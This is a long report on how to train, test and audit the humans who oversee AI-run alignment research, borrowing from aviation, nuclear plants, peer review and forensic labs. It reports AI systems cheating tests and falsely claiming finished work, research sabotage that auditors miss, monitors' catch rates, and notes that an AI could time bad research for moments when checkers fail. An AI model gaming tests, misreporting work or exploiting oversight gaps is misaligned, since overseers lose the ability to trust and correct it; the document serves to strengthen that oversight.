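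A more ambitious goal is for people to overrule the AI when it is wrong, trust it when it is right, and ideally do better with it than either would alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this synergy. To measure it, the company would also have to give the same studies to the AI assistant alone and to overseers without the assistant.

Scores alone do not tell an instructor what to teach. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, show one way to find out. They gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. One program, for example, was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because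 the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got in 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

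People fixed two more defects by other routes. Most people failed, though nearly all of them had already done some extra checking. Many had checked vaguely, for instance by asking the agent to look over its own work. They needed to think about how this particular program could be wrong and choose a test that would show it. An instructor who knew only that they had failed might tell them to check more instead. In five attempts, people saw the revealing output but did not understand it, which calls for different teaching.

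### Which parts need to be realistic

Nobody has tested how realistic such a session must be, so the requirements here are inferences, mostly from the flight experiments. Student pilots learned upset recovery about as well from a desktop program as from a centrifuge, but the program seemed to help less where it responded wrongly to the controls. If the same holds for overseers, the session has to contain the cues they rely on and respond correctly to their actions. The look of the room and the screen should matter much less.

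Many of the cues that a study is flawed are in its logs and code. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in AI-run studies, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. People might do better or worse, but in a session that supplied only the write-up, they would often have to find flaws that the write-up showed no sign of.

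Overseers also need their usual AI assistant, set up in the usual way, because it affects which mistakes they make. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgement should have been most useful. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. The way an assistant presents its help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that fact-checkers who saw only the evidence an AI had found, without its verdict, got 79.3% of cases right when the AI was right, compared with 61.5% without help. When the AI was wrong, seeing the evidence did not lower their accuracy. A company that trained overseers with one kind of assistant and gave them another at work could therefore misjudge how well they would do.

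The write-up should be as persuasive as a real one, and the easiest way to achieve this is to have an AI agent write it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who missed a hidden defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The code looked finished and had passed its checks, and a flawed study in the simulator should look just as finished.

Volume and time pressure are harder to reproduce. In the same experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that one success may be enough to make people relax. A session should therefore include several sound studies in a row and a deadline tight enough that the overseer has to choose what to check.

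A simulator cannot copy the real rate of flaws. If one study in 100 had a serious flaw and each took 90 minutes to review, an overseer would meet one flaw per 150 hours on average, or nearly a month of full-time work. A practical session needs a much higher rate, so it mainly measures how well overseers find flaws when they are looking for them. To learn whether they stay alert day to day, the company would have to plant flaws in their ordinary work.

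Much of the rest can be done with little compute. Agents can finish the studies beforehand, so nobody needs to train a frontier model during the session. Small models are enough when the flaw is in the reasoning, as it is when agents report the luckiest of 20 results. Answering the overseer's requests is the difficult part. An overseer who asks for a score on new questions must get the score that the experiment would really produce. If the staff invent a plausible number, they may teach a wrong lesson, as the desktop flight program could when the simulated plane was close to a stall. Small models help here too, because they train quickly enough for the simulator to run the requested test while the overseer reads something else.

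### Reliance drills and other proposals

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose running reliance drills during ordinary work. In a drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI system give worse advice than the user would have come up with alone, and checks whether the user follows it. They compare this with the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In one example, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients. The AI inserts a small but important medical error in perhaps one email in a thousand, and the system blocks that email if the doctor tries to send it.

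The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to introduce and assesses the risk. After the drill, it looks for any harm the drill caused and helps people who relied on the AI too much. The main trade-off is between realism and safety. An unannounced drill during normal work best shows how people behave, but the planted error might escape the drill. Hunter and colleagues would never run one live in nuclear command and control.

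In alignment research, a company could plant a flaw in a routine study if someone outside the review kept a record of it and removed it before anyone used the result. When a study will decide whether to release a model, the risk of forgetting to remove the flaw seems too great, and a separate training session would be safer.

Hunter and colleagues also outline a trial that they did not run. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. Some would have no AI, some would have AI advice, and some would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. If drills work, students who had them should follow bad advice less often than those who had only the AI advice, without ignoring good advice more often. Overseers could take part in the same kind of trial, with studies in place of medical questions.

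Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, and treat a missed one as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has weakened. A single miss is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the error may have been hard to find. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 75% of the hidden defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, a difference the pilot sessions had not shown. A company would need to know how often other capable overseers miss a flaw before drawing conclusions about one person who missed it.

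Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. For an overseer, that could mean reviewing a study without the usual AI assistant. This would show what the overseer can still do alone, whereas a planted flaw in ordinary work tests the overseer and the assistant together. Their paper argues for these practices but reports no trial of them. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

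In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a test of a company's whole oversight system. An AI system would follow instructions to subvert research in a sealed-off copy of the company's research environment, and the company would record the percentage of attempts it caught. Automated monitors might catch most of them, so a good result would be weak evidence of any one overseer's skill. The test also wouldn't measure how often AI systems attempt subversion without instructions. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate, largely because the copy has to resemble the company's real systems.

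Researchers have already run similar tests. In the 2026 study *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, 31 people who audited research code with AI help did better than chance at telling sabotaged studies from honest ones but were far from reliable. A follow-up that November, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, gave auditors full research records. Several people audited each study, and their combined audits identified only about half of the problems. Anthropic had more success in January when it tested its own pre-release audit, which exposed three deliberately misaligned models and flagged no benign ones.

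Chan and colleagues also suggest counting the defects in a company's real AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people had checked it. These counts would be the nearest thing to an airline's flight data and would need no planted flaws. But a company can count only the defects it eventually finds. It probably also checks risky work more closely, so the work with the most oversight could easily have the most known defects.

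| Proposal | What it would measure | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance drill | Whether a person follows AI advice that is worse than his or her own judgement | Trial designed but not run |
| Planted flaws in ordinary work | How many known errors a reviewer catches | In other professions |
| Unaided check | What the overseer can do without AI | No trial from Mitchell and colleagues |
| Attempts to subvert research | How many attempts the whole oversight system catches | In research studies, but a company-specific version remains to be built |
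| Defect counts | How many errors remain in real work after different amounts of checking | Proposed, and needs a tracking system |

### What journals and crime laboratories have learned

Refereeing a scientific paper is much closer to an overseer's slow judgement than flying is, and researchers have tested referees by planting errors in papers. One study put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The average reviewer found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. These were human errors in a familiar kind of paper, so there is little reason to expect untrained overseers to find most flaws in AI-run studies.

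Training referees has not helped much. In a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, reviewers who used a self-teaching package found more errors than untrained reviewers, but those who attended a workshop did not, as *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports. The gain was marginal and had disappeared after six months, according to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on report quality. The trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible.

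Dissanayake and colleagues' results are more encouraging. People fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They chose better checks and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Part of the gain may have come from practice at the task or from suspicion, as one participant concluded from the feedback that the questions might contain a trap. The second round also came directly after the first. Together with the referee trials, this suggests that overseers could improve quickly with prompt feedback on specific mistakes and then lose much of the benefit within months.

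Medical educators have already built something like the proposed session. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes five neurology papers, each with ten deliberate errors that follow a set curriculum in statistics and research methods. The papers cover several kinds of research, including randomised trials and a study of diagnostic accuracy. Training staff could make a similar set for alignment, including one study that relies on a benchmark and another that examines a model's internals.

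Forensic laboratories have experience with planting tests in ordinary work. Their examiners take regular proficiency tests but know which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* cites evidence that examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and that the results may overstate their accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore adds mock cases to the normal queue. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the center's staff first studied how each section receives and handles evidence, so that the mock cases would look genuine. The programme covers fields from toxicology to fingerprints, so unannounced tests of slow expert work are at least practical.

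### No physics and no catalogue of failures

The main objection to a simulator for overseers is that it would have too little to simulate. A flight simulator calculates how an aircraft moves from well-tested physics, and instructors can choose from decades of recorded failures. No comparable theory predicts how a trained model will behave in a new situation, and nobody has a catalogue of the errors in AI-run alignment research that reviewers tend to miss.

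The lack of physical equations is a smaller problem than it seems, because the session replays a study that agents have already carried out. The staff do need to know the right answer. They know it when they have planted a flaw in the code, but they may not when the question is whether a good score on today's honesty test is any evidence about a much more capable model.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Whether a safety case holds often depends on the answers to such questions, which a simulator cannot mark.

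Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give four arguments that errors in AI-generated research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human research, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

When developers reward AI systems for work that reviewers approve, the systems learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Suppose an AI system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in a large batch of studies, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. If training then removes exactly the errors they caught, the next batch will contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and the same reviewers will catch only 9 of those 50. The research has improved, since 41 errors get through instead of 50, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 18%. They would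 still catch 50% in a simulator that used the old errors.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, where the model under test can see it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Such mistakes may be easy to fix once someone points them out, which makes them good material for a simulator.

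Some future safety arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot understand. Practice would not help overseers find errors in such arguments, but a simulator session could still test whether they admit that they do not understand and withhold approval. This may be difficult when the argument is confidently written and colleagues are waiting.

AI-run studies are more likely than human-run ones to be wrong together, because the agents share training data, training methods and often the same underlying model. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in 10 million if their errors are independent, but 20% if the errors all come from one shared assumption. An overseer who reviews one study at a time cannot notice that the errors are linked, so in some sessions overseers would have to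 review a whole set of studies and judge how strong the combined evidence is.

Bowkis and colleagues add that the volume of AI research makes shared errors harder to trace and gives reviewers less time for each study.

Most of this is argument rather than measurement, though Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. But they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI systems doing research leave detailed logs, which could make their work easier to audit than a person's. The four reasons are therefore better as a forecast of what overseers will face than as a description of what they face now.

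If the forecast is right, it may be hard to tell in time. Minor incidents may reveal that an airline trains its pilots badly before anyone dies, and in most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI system before anyone finds the error.

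### Where the cases could come from

A simulator could use real errors from the past. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 records of AI agents from 21 models working on software and research problems. Some records show unprompted misbehaviour, which is labelled, so training staff could already use them as cases. But the best simple monitors catch 80% to 90% of the labelled cheating and deliberate underperformance while wrongly flagging 5% of other records. Overseers most need to practise on cases that monitors and earlier reviewers missed, and a collection of known errors will contain few of those.

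Varying the cases should help overseers with new errors that share a principle with old ones, as varied practice helped pilots with a new combination of faults. For example, reporting the best of many attempts is the same mistake whether the attempts are training methods, test questions or random starting points. An overseer who understands that mistake has a fair chance of recognising a new version of it. There is much less reason to expect practice on familiar errors to help with a mistake that works in a way nobody has seen before.

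The company could also update the cases for each new generation of models, much as a nuclear plant updates its simulator when engineers change the plant. Those engineers know what they changed, but researchers have to discover which mistakes a new model makes. By the time they have collected enough examples, a newer model may have replaced it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to find those mistakes sooner. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved too recently for the agents to have learned the solutions in training. They could also have non-experts review work that experts can mark reliably. In both cases researchers can get the right answer without relying on the reviewers, so they can see which errors the reviewers missed. A company could run each new model on such problems, pass the results to overseers who do not know the answers, and turn the errors they miss into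 the next set of training cases.

This would start to build the missing catalogue. Bowkis and colleagues propose another source as future work. One team would have an AI hide errors in a body of research, and another team would look for them with AI help, while researchers record which errors go undetected. Both methods can reveal missed errors only where somebody knows the right answer, and nobody knows whether a model more capable than any before it is safe, which is the most important question.

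### When planted flaws look planted

Unrealistic flaws could make overseers worse at the real job, a case of negative transfer. Airports have met this problem on a large scale. Screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, so many airports give them practice and feedback by projecting stored X-ray images of weapons onto the images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% showed a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

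Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected weapons, but they may have caught some of them by noticing faults in the projected images. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for such faults instead of for weapons. They did not measure whether this happens, but they think the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. The faults affected 65% of the images that showed a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed one in a bag.

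Overseers could easily detect a planted flaw from signs that the study had been edited. If the staff edit one file by hand, the logs may no longer match the code, or the edited part may differ in style from the rest. Overseers would soon learn to look for these mismatches, and their scores would rise without any improvement in their ability to judge research. This would be hard to notice from the scores alone. It would be safer to use mistakes that agents made on their own, or to introduce the flaw early and have the agents redo the rest of the study.

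Too many planted flaws could also make overseers suspicious of everything. Hunter and colleagues want a debriefing after each drill partly for this reason. An overseer who rejects sound safety research also does harm, because the company may go without a method that works.

Before using its cases, the company could show experienced overseers an even mix of planted and natural flaws, point out each one, and ask which kind it is. If they guess right much more than half the time, the planted flaws are not realistic enough. This check is equivalent to measuring the rudder pedals in the parked A300.

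Even training on realistic flaws might not improve overseers' work. To find out, a company could train a random half of its overseers, wait six months, and then give all of them studies by a newer model on problems with known answers. It would compare how many of that model's own errors each half caught and how many sound studies each half wrongly rejected. This would be a quasi-transfer test, but with errors that nobody had designed, from a model that the training had not covered.

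## Which rules on schedules, tests and removal from duty would carry over

Airlines and nuclear plants have rules on training time, recent work, testing and removal from duty, because even a realistic simulator does little good if people have no time to use it or if nothing happens when they do badly. Most of these rules could carry over in some form to overseers of automated alignment research. Removing individuals after one failed test would carry over least well, because a test short enough to be practical cannot reliably tell good overseers from poor ones.

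| Rule | In aviation or nuclear power | For overseers | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected training time | Spare crews let operators train during working weeks | Regular days for practice cases | Release deadlines |
| Minimum of recent work | Landings or control-room shifts | Reviews without the AI checker | Skimming to meet a quota |
| Test before any refresher | First-look manoeuvres | Unaided cases at the start of a practice day | Revision the night before |
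| Independent examiners | Regulators supervise employers' own examiners | Outsiders grade a sample or question staff | Examiners who depend on the company |
| Team grading | Grades for crews as well as individuals | A pooled score for the people who review together | Teams assembled for the test |
| Removal after failure | Off duty until retrained | Supervised reviewing, or a halt to the work itself | Unreliable pass marks and too few replacements |

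### Time set aside for training

A nuclear plant can protect training time because it employs enough crews to spare one. An AI company that did the same would need six overseers to do the work of five, and managers would have to keep the sixth in training even in the week before a model release. They would be most tempted to cancel the training then, because a late release would hurt the company sooner than having a slightly less practised overseer would.

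The company does not need to copy the nuclear schedule. Journal referees lost the small gains from their training within six months, which suggests that overseers need frequent short sessions more than a long annual course. Training one day a month would take about 5% of their working time, compared with 17% for nuclear operators who train one week in six. Nobody has tested either schedule on overseers.

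Gan and Gan point out that people who spend equal time in training may not learn equally, so a company should judge its training by how well overseers later do on new cases rather than by hours.

### A minimum of unaided reviewing

A recency rule would require overseers to have recently reviewed a certain number of studies without the usual AI checker and decided whether to accept them. Companies have an economic reason to let this practice lapse, and that reason gets stronger as their checkers improve.

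Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, show why with a mathematical model. In the model, people and an automated checker both look for errors in an organisation's work. People's skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and it chooses the amount that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. A better checker finds most errors on its own, so extra human skill prevents fewer of them while the checker is working. The last hours of practice then prevent too few errors to justify their cost, so the organisation cuts them and has less skill to fall back on when the checker fails.

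The table gives outputs of the model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration and assumed that the organisation rejects 5% of sound work.

| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
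| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. During failures, though, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Carelessness doesn't explain the higher rate, because the organisation suffers all the consequences of the errors it misses and foresees the loss of skill. The first moments of a failure are the most dangerous, and an AI system that wanted to get bad research past its overseers would have reason to wait for those moments.

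The result assumes that people and the checker are substitutes. If a tool makes expert judgement more valuable, for example by flagging results that only an expert can interpret, a better tool could give the organisation reason to keep more skill. The fall in doctors' unaided detection rates after they began using AI in colonoscopies fits Gan and Gan's model, but it could have had other causes. For overseers, the checker could also fail while still running, because a new AI system might make errors that it cannot recognise. Overseers might not notice such a failure, and the organisation in Gan and Gan's model starts rebuilding its skill only because it knows at once that the checker has failed.

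A company might reply that it will retrain people if the checker fails. Gan and Gan use simple arithmetic to show why a promise to retrain is not enough. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. The company has to make four decisions before then, and people who start at 1 will have fallen to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 by the second, third and fourth. To have a skill of 1 left for the fourth decision, they must start with

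1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372,

or 37% more than the work requires. The company can hold less if trainees are already on their way, or if reviewing by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. It may need no reserve at all if it can postpone decisions until the checker is working again. A pilot cannot do that in mid-air, but an overseer often can, provided that managers accept the delay.

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below the minimum. The company would base the minimum on the share of errors it needs people to catch, not on hours. An overseer who came back after six months on another project might review alongside a colleague for a week, much as lapsed reactor operators do on shift.

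Overseers could meet any such quota by skimming. Bodkin and colleagues found signs that reviewing in open-source AI projects may have become less thorough between early 2024 and June 2026. Among code changes with no detectable AI use, about 80% were still reviewed by another person, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For changes with detectable AI use, they fell to 36% of that rate. A rule that counted reviews would have missed most of this decline. But comments are only a rough sign of attention, and cleaner code may need fewer of them.

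### Testing before any refresher

As in airlines' first-look testing, overseers would start a practice day by working through cases without help, before any teaching. The instructor would use the results to decide what to teach. The reactor rules in the eCFR similarly require requalification tests that show where operators need retraining. Overseers who know the date can study the night before, so a company would learn more if it sometimes gave the cases on an ordinary working day.

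A score for these cases has to count false alarms, meaning sound studies that the overseer rejects, as well as the flaws caught. Researchers who study detection combine the two in the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(share of flawed studies rejected) − z(share of sound studies rejected).

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. An overseer who rejects flawed and sound studies at the same rate has a d′ of 0, which is no better than guessing.

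Suppose an overseer rejects 50% of flawed studies and 5% of sound ones. Then d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. If a manager asks for more caution, the same overseer might reject 79% of flawed studies and 20% of sound ones. The catch rate has risen by 29 points, but d′ is still about 1.645 because the overseer has become more suspicious but no better at telling flawed studies from sound ones. A company that ignored false alarms could easily mistake the higher catch rate for a result of training.

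However, suspicion can be useful in an emergency. In the model, if the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. A laboratory that did this would hold back more sound studies until the checker was working again.

Gan and Gan measure skill as squared d′ minus the squared d′ of people without the specialist training, because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. With their illustrative value of 0.25 for untrained people, a 5% false-alarm rate and a checker that contributes nothing once it fails, a team needs enough reserve to catch about 60% of errors at the first of the four decisions if it must still catch 50% at the fourth. A team that starts at 50% will catch about 41% by the fourth.

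A company can use the same measure to see how well people use the checker, by testing people alone, the checker alone and the two together. If the combined score is lower than the two should achieve together, people may be deferring to the checker, or both may be relying on the same evidence. Retesting the checker alone on new work could also reveal that it has stopped catching some errors.

### Who should examine the overseers

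Airlines and nuclear plants mostly test their own staff under a regulator's supervision. From 1987 to 1994, however, every US reactor operator also had to pass a test given by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission during each six-year licence. The agency's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) explains why it introduced this rule and later dropped it.

The NRC judged 10 of the first 79 training programmes it evaluated to be unsatisfactory, but only 6 in the next 120 evaluations. Operators' pass rate rose from 83% to 91%. In a trial in late 1991, NRC examiners and the plants' own evaluators independently graded the same crews and reached similar results. The NRC concluded that its examiners were largely repeating the plants' work and would do more good by inspecting the training programmes. It kept the right to test operators itself if it lost confidence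 in a plant.

Vermont objected that tests by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had exposed an unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant, and Illinois doubted that plants would maintain their standards without regular independent testing. The NRC replied that its new inspections, in which its examiners would grade some of the tests that the plant also graded, would have found the problem too. Plants may have raised their pass rates partly by learning what the NRC's examiners wanted.

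The NRC reduced its role only after outside examiners had tested operators directly for years and found that the plants graded them competently. An AI company that began by grading its own overseers would have no such record. It could start to build one by having an outside examiner grade a sample of the overseers' answers without seeing the company's grades. This would cost much less than having outsiders run every test.

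Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research or development. The company would have to stop any work that those people could not explain. Whoever directed the AI agents and accepted their results counts as responsible, so the auditors would often question overseers.

The auditors would pick some work at random and some because people seemed to have reviewed it too lightly. They would study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, which might last up to 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defence. The team could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. Members would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and know the results well. They would have to say if they had learned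 an answer only after finishing the work, because the audit is about what they understood at the time.

If agents reported only the luckiest of 20 results, an auditor might ask the overseer how many versions the agents tried and how they chose among them. An overseer who could not answer would fail that part of the audit, but one who knew the answer and saw nothing wrong with it could pass, because Bodkin and colleagues' grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement as matters for advice, not failures of understanding. An audit can therefore show whether overseers know what the agents did, but planted flaws are a better test of whether they can tell when the agents' work is wrong.

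Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access to its models. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest remedy is to make outside audits compulsory and stop companies from choosing their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise covers tests of what staff understand. Comprehension audits remain a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature.

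### Grading the team

Few people understand every part of a large AI study. One overseer may know the statistics while another can follow the code. Comprehension audits allow for this by requiring only that someone on the team can answer each important question. The team is vulnerable if the only expert on one part leaves, so Bodkin and colleagues would give those who build on the expert's work a deadline for relearning it. They suggest two months for important systems.

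A team's grade means little if its members don't normally work together. Nuclear plants used to rearrange their crews for NRC examinations, grouping operators whose licences were about to expire. To prevent something similar, FAA guidance requires airlines to train and test pilots in normal crews, pairing a working captain with a working first officer whenever practical. An AI company could likewise send its best explainers to every audit, so Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors check who attends against records of who did the work.

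The company also has to look at each role separately. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle. A laboratory could similarly hire many people to check code and still have too few who can judge whether ten studies add up to a convincing safety argument.

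A team score is more precise than an individual one. Suppose 20 overseers each judge five flawed and five sound studies, so that the team judges 100 of each. If they reject 50% of the flawed studies and 5% of the sound ones, Gan and Gan calculate that the team's d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the measured score would usually fall within 0.5 of the true one. For a single overseer's ten studies, the same formula gives a standard error of about 1.1. The formula is unreliable for so few cases, but the score would clearly be too uncertain to distinguish a novice from an expert.

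Most of the uncertainty in the team's score comes from the sound studies, because false alarms are rare and hard to count accurately. With 400 sound studies instead of 100, the standard error would fall to 0.16.

These figures assume that the studies are about equally difficult, the overseers are about equally skilled, their judgements are independent, and the bell-curve model fits. If all 20 overseers judge the same ten studies, one unusually hard flaw will affect everybody's results, and the score will be much less precise. A good team score also doesn't prove that every member is good. With 200 separate studies, the company could tell that a team that catches 50% of errors is far below a target of 90%, but it could not reliably detect a gradual decline, such as a 15% loss of skill since the last test.

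### Removing the person or stopping the work

Airlines and nuclear plants can take people off duty when they fail a test. For overseers, the difficulty is that a short test will often give the wrong answer. Suppose a test contains five planted flaws and the pass mark is four. If an overseer has the same chance p of finding each flaw, and finding one does not affect the chance of finding another, the probability of a pass is

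5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table compares this test with one that has four times as many flaws.

| Share of all flaws the overseer finds | Chance of finding at least 4 of 5 | Chance of finding at least 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 2% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

On the short test, nearly one in five of the weaker overseers would pass and 8% of the stronger ones would fail. A strong overseer who took it twice a year for two years would have a 29% chance of failing at least once. A weak one who was allowed one retake would have a 34% chance of passing at least one of the two attempts.

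The longer test is much fairer but takes too long. Adding 20 sound studies would bring the total to 40, which would take an overseer 60 hours at 90 minutes each. Both tests would also need a limit on false alarms.

It would make more sense to treat a failed short test as a reason for closer attention. Airlines already do this with pilots who fail an evaluation, putting them on a more intensive schedule that FAA guidance calls special tracking. Airlines may also use it for new captains, pilots who have been away for a long time, and those who ask for it. An overseer on special tracking could keep reviewing studies while a colleague countersigned each decision. After enough cases, the company would know whether the failure was bad luck. The FAA also expects airlines to decide in advance when they will stop offering a pilot more training, and an AI company would need a similar limit.

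In Bodkin and colleagues' audits, by contrast, failure has consequences for the work but not for the individual. If a team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. The pause stays in force during an appeal, and the appeal board relies mainly on the original meeting so that the team cannot study and try again. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw what it has already released.

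Nobody should face discipline or a worse performance review over an audit, partly because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cram or cheat. Managers may find this rule hard to keep when a failed audit has delayed a product launch.

For the slow judgement, stopping the work is generally a better rule than removing an overseer, because the danger comes from relying on a study that nobody has properly checked, and removing one person does not make the study safer. But the rule affects only work that auditors examine. According to Bodkin and colleagues, if a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. A modest programme could therefore discover a widespread loss of understanding but would miss most isolated cases.

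Removing a person from duty makes more sense for the fast halt, because a company can check directly whether someone on call answers the alert, knows how to stop a run and does so in time. Anyone who cannot do this should come off the rota until they can.

### Small staffs, new models and no licence to lose

A team of three overseers loses a third of its capacity when one comes off duty. The company then has to slow the research or review it less carefully, and it will be tempted to review less carefully unless it has committed in advance to slowing down. Precise scores are also harder to get with a small team. Five overseers would each have to judge 40 studies, half of them flawed, to reach the total that 20 overseers could reach by judging ten each. Companies could share practice cases so that each has fewer to prepare, although they might be reluctant to reveal their methods to competitors.

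The financial cost would be modest. Judging 200 studies at 90 minutes each takes 300 hours, or about $45,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for a human researcher. Bodkin and colleagues plan a three-month pilot of at least 22 comprehension audits. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's time, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to its systems. Few people understand frontier AI research well enough to do this work, and audits would take them away from research.

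New models are a more serious problem for any fixed schedule, because an AI company may replace its research agents several times a year. In the reserve calculation, this counts as faster skill loss, even if overseers forget nothing. If each new model made 30% of their skill obsolete, a four-period delay in retraining would require a starting stock of 1 ÷ 0.7³, or 2.9 times what the work needs, compared with 1.4 times for a two-period delay. The company should therefore focus more on retraining quickly than on building a large reserve. It should also test overseers whenever it introduces a new model, as well as at set dates.

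A pilot who fails a check cannot legally fly for the airline, even if its management wants them to. No outside body licenses overseers, so a company that removes one from duty can reinstate them at any time. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. But Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

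Until a regulator requires these rules, a company could write them into its published safety framework and give outside auditors the results. It could still change the framework, but outsiders would be more likely to notice. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition may lead companies to weaken their audits, and they see a legal requirement as the strongest safeguard. They would start with a pilot program that has no power to stop work. That seems wise while nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. They want auditors to agree at least 90% of the time before anyone relies on the grades.

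### Overseers less able than the systems they check

The rules for pilots and reactor operators assume that a well-trained person can do the job. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseeing AI effectively may sometimes be beyond human ability, and that bad oversight arrangements can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. If overseers score well on test cases that experts can settle, a company could then become too confident in its oversight.

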